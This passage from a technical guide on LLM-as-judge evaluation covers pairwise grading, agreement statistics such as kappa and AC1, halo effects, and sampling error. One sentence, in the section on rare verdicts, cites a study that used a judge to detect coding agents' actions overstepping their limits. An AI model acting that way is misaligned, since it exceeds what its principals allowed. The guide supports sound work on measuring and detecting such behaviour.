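A team may save money by comparing every model with one fixed baseline instead of with every other model. If the baseline is weak, the best models win nearly every comparison, and their win rates cluster together just as rubric scores do.

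Suppose two models are 4 and 5 logits stronger than the baseline. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they would beat it 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, or about 196 and 199 times over 200 prompts. A few chance verdicts could erase that difference. If the two models were compared directly, the stronger one would win 73% of the time, or about 146 times out of 200, because they are one logit apart.

| | Model at 4 | Model at 5 |
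|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a baseline at 0 | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Win rate against a baseline at 4.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| Win rate against each other | 26.9% | 73.1% |

With a stronger baseline, at 4.5 logits, the gap in win rates grows from 1.1 points to 24.4. Raising the baseline this way lets a team avoid the ceiling without changing the prompts or the rubric. The team has to choose a new baseline again as models improve, however, and win rates against different baselines are not directly comparable. A Bradley–Terry model can put them on a common scale if some models have been compared with both baselines.

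All these figures assume that the judge can detect the difference between the two models. If it can't, each model will win half of their direct comparisons, whatever the baseline.

### What comparisons cost

Comparing every pair of 20 models on 200 prompts takes 38,000 comparisons, or 76,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while absolute grading takes 4,000 scores. Each comparison also takes more compute than a score because the judge has to read two answers. Repeating every comparison 11 times for a stable majority would raise the total to 836,000.

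Teams rarely need to compare every possible pair of models. Bradley–Terry can estimate strengths from some of the pairs, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other. If A has been compared with B, and B with C, Bradley–Terry can place A relative to C, though less precisely than if A and C had been compared directly.

Absolute scores can also show which comparisons to skip. In *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), people rated how pleasant sensations felt on their skin, then compared only those pairs whose ratings differed by less than two points. The comparisons mostly kept the original order and separated sensations that had received similar ratings. A team could likewise score every model answer and compare only those with close scores.

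A judge can also derive its grading criteria from comparisons. In *SCAN*, Wang and colleagues had several models answer each prompt, then asked a judge to compare those answers and list their differences. The judge weighted the differences and used them as criteria to score all other answers one at a time, which avoids comparing every pair. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, accuracy rose from 57% under ordinary absolute grading to 70%. With GPT-4.1, it rose from 61% to 72%. Part of DeepSeek-R1's gain came from showing it a graded sample answer for reference, so the method isn't purely absolute. With the criteria but no sample answer, its accuracy was 65%.

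### What comparisons leave out

A pairwise verdict usually doesn't record how much better the winner was. Suppose model A is slightly clearer than model B on 190 of 200 medical prompts, but recommends a dangerous dose on the other 10. A wins 95% of the comparisons, but a checklist with a heavy penalty for dangerous advice could put B ahead.

A pairwise verdict also doesn't show what the winner did well. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a team can work out which answer won from two sets of checklist verdicts, but not the reverse.

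Strengths estimated from comparisons within one prompt also aren't on the same scale as those from another. Suppose a judge separately ranks five answers to an easy question and five to a hard one. The best answer to the hard question may be worse than the worst answer to the easy one, but the two sets of strengths can look identical. Their spread can also differ, because a judge may be more decisive about one set than the other. A team therefore can't use these strengths to count how many answers are good enough or to find the prompts where every model does badly.

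### Joining a tournament to a checklist

Schmidt and colleagues combine pairwise comparison and absolute grading to recover a common scale. Their judge works in two stages and grades search results rather than models' answers.

In the first, the judge sees ten documents at a time and rates how relevant each is to the search query. The method keeps only the rating differences within each group and uses Bradley–Terry to combine them into one ranking per query. In the second, the judge answers five yes/no questions about each document, ranging from whether it is on topic to whether it covers the topic in depth. The questions are the same for every query, so they can link the queries.

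For each query, the method looks for an amount to add to the tournament scores and a number to multiply them by, so that the scores predict the yes/no answers:

*P*(document meets criterion *c*) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(τθ + α − β))

Here θ is the document's tournament score, τ stretches all the scores for that query, and α shifts them. The criterion has a difficulty β and a slope γ, which are the same for every query. Because τ is always positive, the documents for a query stay in their original order.

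The criterion "directly answers the question" had a difficulty of 0.71 and a slope of 1.16. Suppose two documents for different queries both have a tournament score of 1, so the tournament alone would not distinguish them. α is −2 for the first query, where few documents meet the criteria, and 1 for the second, where many do. With τ at 1 for both, the first document has a 12% chance of directly answering its question and the second has an 82% chance.

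To test the method, 46 people graded 2,268 documents without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 with the tournament scores alone to 0.795 after the adjustment. How much each query's scores had to be stretched varied about threefold, so adding a constant to them would not have been enough.

The checklist alone separated about as many pairs of search systems as the checklist and tournament together. The tournament added an ordering among documents with the same checklist results. When three other models compared the top ten documents chosen with and without the tournament, they preferred those chosen with it in 81% to 99% of the queries where they had a preference. These judges were also models, so they may share some of the first judge's preferences.

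Small differences in the final score still did not reliably predict people's preferences. When two systems' results for a query differed by at least 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, people preferred the higher-scoring system 97% of the time. When the difference was below 0.02, they did so 47% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The human graders answered questions much like those on the checklist, which makes agreement more likely. Schmidt and colleagues also worked for Cohere, which funded the study and sells two of the 14 systems they compared. They suggest that the method could work for models' answers but have not tried it. The method would need some criteria that apply to every prompt. Most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to particular conversations, so a team would have to add a few general ones, such as whether the answer is accurate and safe to follow.

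### Which format to use

Pairwise grading works well for choosing between a few strong models whose answers often get the same absolute score, particularly on long tasks such as coding, where there is a lot to compare. The judge should see each pair of answers in both orders and be allowed to call a tie, and the models should be compared with each other or with a strong baseline. Pairwise grading is a poor choice when one model writes in a more confident or elaborate style, unless people check that the judge isn't rewarding the style. It is also risky for a new kind of model when the judge has only seen older ones.

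Absolute grading is better when the answer has to meet a standard, such as being safe to give to a patient. It is also better for tracking a product over time, comparing many models efficiently, and finding out what went wrong. It works best when the judge can check each criterion without seeing another answer.

Many teams could use both methods. In the invented test, model A might have scored one point higher than B on 30 prompts and tied with it on the other 170. Comparing the tied pairs in both orders would take 340 more calls. If A won most of them, its lead would look more convincing. If B won most, people would need to read some of those pairs to decide whether B's answers were better or only sounded better.

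## Agreement and reliability when nearly every score is high

To decide whether to trust a judge, a team usually has people grade some of the same answers and reports how well the two sets of grades match. When nearly every answer gets a high score, one statistic for measuring this match can be close to 1 and another close to 0 for the same grades.

### The measures and what each one ignores

Percent agreement is the share of answers that get the same score from both graders. Its weakness is that two graders who pass nearly everything will usually agree, even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

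κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement the graders would reach if each assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own pass rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

| Measure | What it is | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Share of answers with the same score | Agreement by chance |
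| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance between two graders | How far apart two different scores are |
| Weighted kappa | Kappa with smaller penalties for near misses | Which grader is more lenient |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 minus observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement, for any number of graders | Which grader gave which score |
| Gwet's AC1 | Kappa with a different estimate of chance | Whether graders fail the same answers, when failures are rare |
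| Intraclass correlation | Share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers | How large the errors are in points |
| Correlation | How closely two sets of scores rise and fall together | Constant leniency, and compression |

The choice of agreement statistic matters even when people do all the grading. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people graded a chatbot's answers for correctness from 0 to 2. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.687, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.519. The graders often split between a 1 and a 2, which counts as a small disagreement in alpha and a complete one in Fleiss' kappa.

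Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that five common coefficients, including the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, are identical when every verdict is yes or no. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are nearly identical on such data, differing by about 0.001 with three judges, 100 answers and a kappa of 0.6. A paper that reports several of these statistics for a yes-or-no checklist therefore has only one piece of evidence.

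None of these coefficients shows whether a judge is lenient or severe. In the guide's worked example, humans pass 50 of 100 answers, the judge passes 60, and kappa is 0.40. If the two sets of verdicts were swapped, the judge would be more severe than the humans, but kappa would still be 0.40.

### High agreement, kappa below zero

Suppose a judge and a human each pass 95 of 100 answers and agree on 90.

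| | Human passes | Human fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 90 | 5 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 0 |

Suppose two judges each pass 95 of 100 answers and agree on 90. By chance, they would both pass an answer 0.95 × 0.95 of the time and both fail it 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, so the expected chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.905. Cohen's kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If each judge had passed 50 answers and they had still agreed on 90, *p*ₑ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

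Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and many researchers treat it as a defect in kappa. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses Gwet's AC1 instead, on the grounds that kappa overestimates chance agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. AC1 has the same formula as kappa but a different *p*ₑ. For pass/fail verdicts, *p*ₑ is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two graders' pass rates. In the example, *p*ₑ is only 0.095, and AC1 is 0.89.

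We can see which number is more useful by comparing this judge with a better one that fails 90% of bad answers and passes 90% of good ones. We treat the human verdicts as correct.

| | First judge, 5% of answers bad | Better judge, 5% bad | Better judge, 50% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers caught | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

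Kappa's critics have a point, since the better judge's kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.43 just because the answers got better. Kappas from different sets of answers therefore aren't comparable. But when only 5% of the answers are bad, kappa is the only one of the three statistics that distinguishes a judge that catches 90% of them from one that catches none. AC1 is even slightly higher for the judge that catches none. A judge that passed every answer would have an AC1 of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.

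So in the original example, kappa correctly indicates that the grades contain no evidence that the judge can tell good answers from bad ones. But the grades are only weak evidence that it can't, because the human failed just five answers. A judge that catches 30% of bad answers would miss all five about 17% of the time. If the judge and the human had failed two of the same answers, kappa would have been 0.37.

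### The same problem in real data

*Polistemics* (2026) had a panel of three judges check models' answers about politics and elections. On impartiality, 96.6% of the verdicts were passes, and all three judges agreed 93.0% of the time. On whether the answers expressed the right degree of certainty, 35.9% were passes, and all three agreed 92.5% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, however, was 0.292 for impartiality and 0.892 for certainty.

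The low kappa reflects a real difference. It implies that when one judge failed an answer for impartiality, a second judge also failed it about 32% of the time, compared with 96% for certainty. The impartiality figures come from 56,985 cases, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the low agreement. AC1 for impartiality was 0.95, which is reassuring for estimating the overall pass rate but misleading for identifying biased answers.

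Sometimes the data contain too few examples of one verdict to measure reliability well. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated 300 replies into five languages for *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* and checked whether judges gave the same verdicts in all six versions. The replies mostly gave advice in fields such as finance, and almost none were refusals. When asked whether a reply was a refusal, the judges Command A and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching verdicts 99.89% and 99.88% of the time, but their alphas were 0.00 and 0.86.

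A single "yes" among Command A's 1,800 verdicts would produce its figures. Seven "yes" verdicts would produce almost exactly Gemini's figures if six of them were for the six versions of one reply. The difference between no reliability and high reliability could therefore be due to one reply.

Researchers can also be too quick to blame the paradox. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to look for actions by coding agents that overstepped their limits. Its kappa with human graders was 0.85 for one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds, which the paper attributes largely to their rarity. But when violations are this rare, a negative kappa means that the judge and the humans flagged almost none of the same cases, which matters to anyone relying on the judge to find those violations.

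The way a dataset records its labels can also create the problem. The usual software for running judges on RewardBench always puts the better answer of each pair first. The correct verdict is therefore always "first", so kappa is 0 for every judge, however accurate. When Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) randomized the order in *Reliability without Validity*, kappa for 21 judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

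When every verdict is the same, kappa is zero divided by zero. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) records such cases as 0, while Rao and Callison-Burch recommend marking them as not available, since readers may take a 0 to mean that the judge failed. They also recommend publishing the counts of both kinds of error and, for a checklist, looking at each criterion separately. In their example, kappa is 0.9 for a common criterion and 0.2 for a rare one. Pooling all the verdicts gives about 0.85, which hides the judge's poor agreement on the rare criterion.

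The better remedy is to grade more bad answers. A team could have people look for failures or plant some, then report the share of bad answers the judge catches and the share of good answers it wrongly fails. Unlike kappa, these rates don't automatically change with the mix of good and bad answers, though they depend on how hard the faults are to spot.

### Reliability depends on the answers

With rating scales, the equivalent of having too few failures is having answers of similar quality. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences:

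reliability = σ²ₜ / (σ²ₜ + σ²ₑ)

where σ²ₜ is the variance of the true scores and σ²ₑ is the variance of the errors. If true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and errors a standard deviation of 1, reliability is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. Now suppose the team tests only strong models, and the standard deviation of the true scores halves to 1. The judge makes errors of the same size as before, but reliability falls to 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5.

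A judge that compresses the scale can cause the same fall in reliability. If it halves every difference in quality but its errors stay the same size, the variance due to quality also drops from 4 to 1. A reliability of 0.5 therefore can't show whether the answers are similar in quality or the judge is compressing the scale. A team needs human grades or answers of known quality to tell which.

A team can therefore also raise a judge's reliability by adding bad answers to the test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that its own agreement figures benefited from a sample chosen to include a wide range of scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual skills, also drew its sample from across the scale, and cautions that agreement within a narrow band of quality isn't informative about whether a judge is valid. This is a fair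 warning about the statistic, but two strong models usually both fall within one narrow band, so high agreement across the whole scale is little evidence that the judge can compare them. The typical error in points, which was 1 in both versions of the example above, is easier to carry over from one set of answers to another.

Averaging several graders raises reliability because their errors partly cancel. *BenGER* (2026), which tests legal reasoning in German, therefore reports two intraclass correlations for its human graders, one for a single grader and one for the average of the group. If one grader's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* similar graders has a reliability of

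*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.996 for their average, which matches the paper's intraclass correlation. The average is only slightly more reliable than a single rater here because the raters agreed so well. A nine-person average with a reliability of 0.90 could come from people whose individual reliability is only 0.50, so a team that plans to replace one grader with a judge should compare the judge with one grader.

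### A statistic that describes the test

Some reliability statistics, such as KR-20, need neither human grades nor a second judge. KR-20 measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, and it is high when answers that meet one item also tend to meet the others. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested whether KR-20 measures the judge's reliability.

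Zhu built 210 short science answers from known parts, so the correct verdict on every checklist item was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them against ten-item checklists and produced usable output for 180. It got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a value of 0.52 here is not evidence of a poor judge.

In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were equal in quality to 0.68 when their quality varied widely. A judge with a 20% error rate could also get about the same KR-20 as one with a 10% error rate if the answers it scored varied more in quality.

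The close match between the KR-20 values of 0.522 and 0.523 was partly luck. Random errors at the judge's error rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But Haiku's errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which made those answers look consistently better than they were and raised KR-20 again.

A related statistic, the dependability index, takes a pass mark into account and is easy to mistake for the share of correct pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of five items, 92.8% of Haiku's decisions were right, but the index was 0.60. For the correct verdicts, the index was 0.54.

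Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on correct verdicts as well, and reporting the judge's two error rates. Haiku credited answers with 10.4% of the items they lacked but missed only 0.1% of the items they contained. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors. Unlike KR-20, these figures show that the judge is lenient and identify the items the team should rewrite.

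### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with people

A judge's verdicts can be almost perfectly consistent across runs and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts in the spring of 2026, with the randomness in each judge's output set to the minimum. When the small Qwen 3 8B judged the same MT-Bench pairs again in the same order, alpha between its runs was 0.992, the highest of the 17 judges they tested this way. But it strongly favored one position. The answer there won about 69% of the time, even though every answer appeared in both positions.

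Agreement between judges has a similar weakness, because models may share the same mistakes. In the hate-speech study by Sachdeva and Boudol, nine language models agreed with one another more than the human raters did on nine of the ten questions. On whether a comment was hate speech, alpha was 0.861 among the models and 0.662 among the humans. The models' agreement with one another was second highest on this question, but their agreement with the typical human rating was lowest, with a weighted kappa of 0.700.

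Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because at least one judge must be wrong if the question has a single right answer. One judge may only be more severe, but a team can check this with rank correlations, which ignore differences in severity. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, three judges had an alpha of only 0.42 on one measure. Their rank correlations were about as low as their alphas across the measures, so adjusting for severity would not have fixed the disagreement.

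Agreement with people is the most relevant of the three, but it depends on who the people are and how the team combines their grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. Agreement among the experts themselves is a useful comparison. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares each judge's kappa with the ten kappas between pairs of its five human graders.

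The test set matters as well. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues' 21 judges agreed with human preferences 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement of about one-third, but that can't fully explain it, because 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. The percentages leave out pairs that the humans called ties, and disagreement on those pairs probably explains most of the gap.

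MT-Bench also made the judges look more alike than they are. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.451 and the much newer GPT-5.4 had 0.457. On JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively correct answer, their kappas were 0.309 and 0.606, and the full set of 21 judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. MT-Bench's labels record people's preferences, which often differ, so even an excellent judge can't match them all, and the benchmark can saturate as a test of judges.

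### Two identical answers

One check needs no human grades at all. If a judge sees the same answer twice, the only right verdict is a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, named their paper after the small current that a light sensor produces in total darkness. They gave two Qwen judges 102 pairs of identical answers, with a neutral prompt and with a stricter one. Neither judge picked a winner even once with either prompt. (With 102 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.)

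A judge that calls every pair a tie would also pass this test, so Usami and colleagues gave the judges pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 82% of the time with the neutral prompt but only 59% with the strict prompt, and its ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 comparisons. The strict prompt also cut its wrong choices from 35 to 16, so it might suit a team that minds a wrong winner much more than a tie. Qwen3.6-35B's accuracy fell less, from 87% to 79%. With the strict prompt, neither judge met the standard for usefulness that the researchers had set in advance.

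A judge can do well overall but poorly on one kind of task. In a larger test with 485 tasks, another Qwen judge never preferred one of two identical answers, and with the strict prompt it chose the better answer in 80% of comparisons. But on tasks that tested whether answers followed precise instructions, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%).

Combining results from different tests can also suggest a serious problem with ordinary answers that the judge doesn't have. Llama 3.1 8B correctly called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text, but it picked a winner in all 80 pairs where both answers were blank. The combined error rate is 67%, and all the errors came from the blank pairs.

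### Halo

When a rubric has several criteria, a judge's overall impression of an answer can influence every score (the halo effect). For example, a judge impressed by a fluent answer may also rate it as accurate and complete without checking either.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) used the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard Auto. Four judges compared each model's answers with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, so the five criteria provided little more information than one.

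Halo would produce that pattern, but this isn't proof of halo, because better models may really be more correct, more complete and better written all at once. A direct test would change one quality and leave the rest alone. For example, a team could replace the correct drug dose in a clear, well-organized answer with a wrong one and have the judge grade both versions. The accuracy score should fall, but if the clarity score falls too, the judge is showing halo.

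Halo also makes a judge look more reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which extends KR-20 to rating scales, rises as scores on the criteria become more closely correlated. With five criteria and an average correlation of 0.3, alpha is about 0.68. If halo alone raises the average correlation to 0.93, alpha rises to about 0.99. A high alpha is therefore not evidence that the judge applied the criteria separately.

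Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the five scores explained the overall verdict. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left about 90% unexplained without written reasoning and 71% with it. The analysis allowed for criteria that mattered more in combination, so the unexplained variation didn't come from assuming a simple weighting of the criteria.

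This finding and halo can both be true if the verdict contains a lot of error of its own, or if it also depends on things outside the rubric. Otherwise, an impression that drives all five scores should drive the verdict too. The difference between the two explanations matters when comparing models, because random error mostly cancels over 500 prompts, while a consistent preference for something outside the rubric doesn't. These judges were small or old even by 2025 standards, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

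After Arena-Hard Auto converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ratings hide how poorly the judges followed the rubric. Some of the improvement is legitimate, since combining many verdicts removes random error. But the conversion also hides contradictory preferences, and readers can't tell from the smooth ranking whether the judge based its verdicts on the rubric.

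Grading each criterion in a separate call reduced halo in Sunkavalli's audit. When Feuer and colleagues did this, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of models stayed much the same. They take this as a sign that grading all the criteria together didn't cause the problems. But the ranking could have stayed stable even if the criteria had become less closely correlated.

If the halo effect is strong, a judge that scores model A above model B on accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone may be recording a single impression four times rather than finding four separate advantages. The rubric's weights would then hardly matter, and a model that was clearer but less accurate could score higher on both clarity and accuracy.

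## Sampling noise and the smallest gap an evaluation can detect

In the invented test of 200 prompts, model A led model B by 0.15 points, but repeating the test would give a somewhat different gap. The team needs to know how much the gap could vary before announcing that A is better.

### Five sources of random variation

| What could have been different | Does more prompts reduce it? | What else reduces it |
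|---|---|---|
| The prompts the team chose | Yes | Giving both models the same prompts |
| The answers the models happened to write | Yes | Several answers per prompt |
| The judge's score for the same answer on another run | Yes | Repeated grading |
| The judge | No | More judges |
| The wording of the judging prompt | No | More wordings |

Each new prompt brings new answers and new grades, so chance differences of the first three kinds gradually cancel. The last two kinds don't, because one judge with one judging prompt usually grades everything. If that combination favors A by 0.1 points, increasing the number of prompts from 200 to 20,000 won't remove the advantage.

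Teams often try to make a judge's scores repeatable by setting its temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges grade the same answers from ten models ten times at this setting. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped 4.9% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 0.13%. On Thai bar-exam essays, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) likewise found that Claude 4.6 Opus gave nearly the same scores each time, while GPT-5.4 Pro's scores for the same essay had an average standard deviation of 0.39.

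This randomness mostly averages out. Gemini's reruns never changed which models were in its top three or top five. But when Ayyagari also resampled the prompts, 4 to 6 of the 9 pairs of neighboring models were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because of the choice of prompts. An error bar based only on reruns is therefore much too short. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, publishes such error bars, and they separate 4 of 16 neighboring pairs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recalculated them to allow for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, and all 16 pairs overlapped.

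### The standard error of a paired difference

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides the standard tools for estimating sampling noise, treating the prompts as a random sample from a much larger population of similar prompts. The standard error is the typical distance between the sample's average score and the population's. For one model, it is *s* / √*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the model's scores and *n* is the number of prompts.

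Suppose both models' scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, which is about what a model would have if it mostly scored 8 to 10 but got a 5 on one prompt in twenty. Each average then has a standard error of 1 / √200, or 0.071. If the two models had answered different prompts, their errors would be independent, and the standard error of the gap would be √(0.071² + 0.071²), or 0.10. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the interval for the gap would be 0.15 ± 0.20. This interval includes zero, so B could be the better model.

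But the models answered the same prompts, and a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared difficulty. If *d* is the difference on one prompt, its variance is

Var(*d*) = *s*ₐ² + *s*ᵦ² − 2*r* *s*ₐ*s*ᵦ

where *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ are the two models' standard deviations and *r* is the correlation between their scores. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 1 + 1 − 1.2, or 0.8. The standard error of the gap is √(0.8 / 200), or 0.063, and the interval is 0.15 ± 0.12. It runs from 0.03 to 0.27 and excludes zero.

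Pairing needs no extra judging, but it requires the score on each prompt, which developers often don't publish. The same gap of 0.15 can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how much the difference in scores varies from prompt to prompt. If A scored one point higher on 30 prompts and tied on the other 170, the interval would run from 0.10 to 0.20. If A scored one point higher on 115 and one point lower on 85, it would run from 0.01 to 0.29.

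When only averages are available, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The two are exactly equal when the models' scores have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5. In the invented test, the standard error is 0.063 for the paired difference and 0.071 for one model's score. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, so a team using rubric scores should check its own correlation.

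These intervals also assume that the claim is about more than the 200 prompts in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to the second, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant for the benchmark but not for the population. The claim that A is better than B at answering patients, rather than just that A scored higher on our test, is about the wider population.

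### Prompts that come in groups

The calculation so far treats the 200 prompts as independent. Suppose they are five questions about each of 40 patient cases. If A scores higher than B on one question about a case, it will probably score higher on several of the others, so the five differences contain less information than differences on questions from five separate cases would.

Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

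SE = (1/*n*) √[Σ over groups (Σ within group (*d* − *d̄*))²]

where *d̄* is the average difference. With groups of equal size *m*, this multiplies the ordinary standard error by about √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between differences in the same group. With five questions per case and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.48. The margin grows from ±0.12 to ±0.18, and the interval includes zero again.

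The correction for clustering can be much larger on tests like DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage. Miller found that the clustered standard error on DROP was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The same problem arises with checklists, because many criteria apply to the same answer. A team using HealthBench should therefore calculate the standard error from its 5,000 conversations, not its 48,562 criteria. MT-Bench also has this problem, because its 160 ratings per model come from 80 questions.

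### The smallest gap a test can find

Before running a test, a team can work out its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that the test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good. The 0.84 is the extra distance needed for 80% of tests to produce a significant result. The two add up to 2.8, and multiplying that by the invented test's standard error of 0.063 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.18.

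The observed gap of 0.15 is smaller than 0.18 but still significant, because an observed gap only has to exceed 0.12 for its confidence interval to exclude zero. The 0.18 figure is how large a true gap must be for the test to detect it reliably. If A's true lead were exactly 0.15, a test of this size would detect it 66% of the time.

Solving for the number of prompts gives

*n* = 2.8² × Var(*d*) / δ²

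where δ is the gap the team wants to detect. Detecting a true gap of 0.15 with 80% probability takes about 280 prompts, and a gap of 0.05 takes about 2,500. Dividing the gap by three multiplies the number of prompts by nine. In Miller's own example, detecting a 3-point difference in percentage scores takes 969 questions.

A test that is too small also exaggerates the gaps it finds. If A's true lead is 0.05 and an observed gap must exceed 0.12 to be significant, any significant result in A's favor overstates the lead by a factor of about 2.5 or more.

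### More prompts or more answers

Wang divides the variation in the paired difference into two parts. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from models giving different answers to the same question. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the prediction noise, which is usually the larger part in paired comparisons. HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, shows how much this can matter. For two models that solve about half of the problems, Wang estimates the gap needed for significance at the 5% level:

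| Analysis | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2–4 points |

With a rubric judge, averaging also reduces the noise from the judge's inconsistency. Suppose that in the invented test, 0.3 of the variance of 0.8 is data noise and 0.5 comes from the answers and the judge's randomness. If each model wrote four answers to every prompt, the variance would fall to 0.3 + 0.5/4, or about 0.43, and the margin would fall from ±0.12 to ±0.09. Using 800 different prompts would take the same number of grades and cut the margin to ±0.06. New prompts are therefore better when a team can get them, but each may need its own expert-written checklist, while extra answers need only computing time.

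A team that averages scores should usually grade new answers instead of regrading old ones, because this also averages out the variation in what the models write.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature of the models under test to reduce noise. For example, a model's chance of answering correctly might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true/false questions. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 with or without the change, but at zero temperature, averaging several answers per question no longer reduces it. Lowering the temperature can also change the model's average score.

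### If another judge had graded the answers

The interval of 0.15 ± 0.12 applies to one judge and one judging prompt. Now suppose that the gap varies across reasonable choices of both, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The variances add:

SE = √(0.063² + 0.10²) = 0.118

The margin for a single judge widens to ±0.23, so the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.38 and includes zero. More prompts reduce only the first term:

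| Prompts | Judges, each with its own judging prompt | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | ±0.23 |
| 800 | 1 | ±0.21 |
| Unlimited | 1 | ±0.20 |
| 200, split among the judges | 5 | ±0.15 |
| 800, split among the judges | 5 | ±0.11 |

Splitting the prompts among five judges takes no more grades than using one judge. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose this method, with the judges taking turns through a shuffled list of prompts. Each judge should grade both models' answers to its prompts, so that its leniency still cancels. (The margins treat the 0.10 as known. A team that estimates it from a handful of judges should use a multiplier larger than 1.96.)

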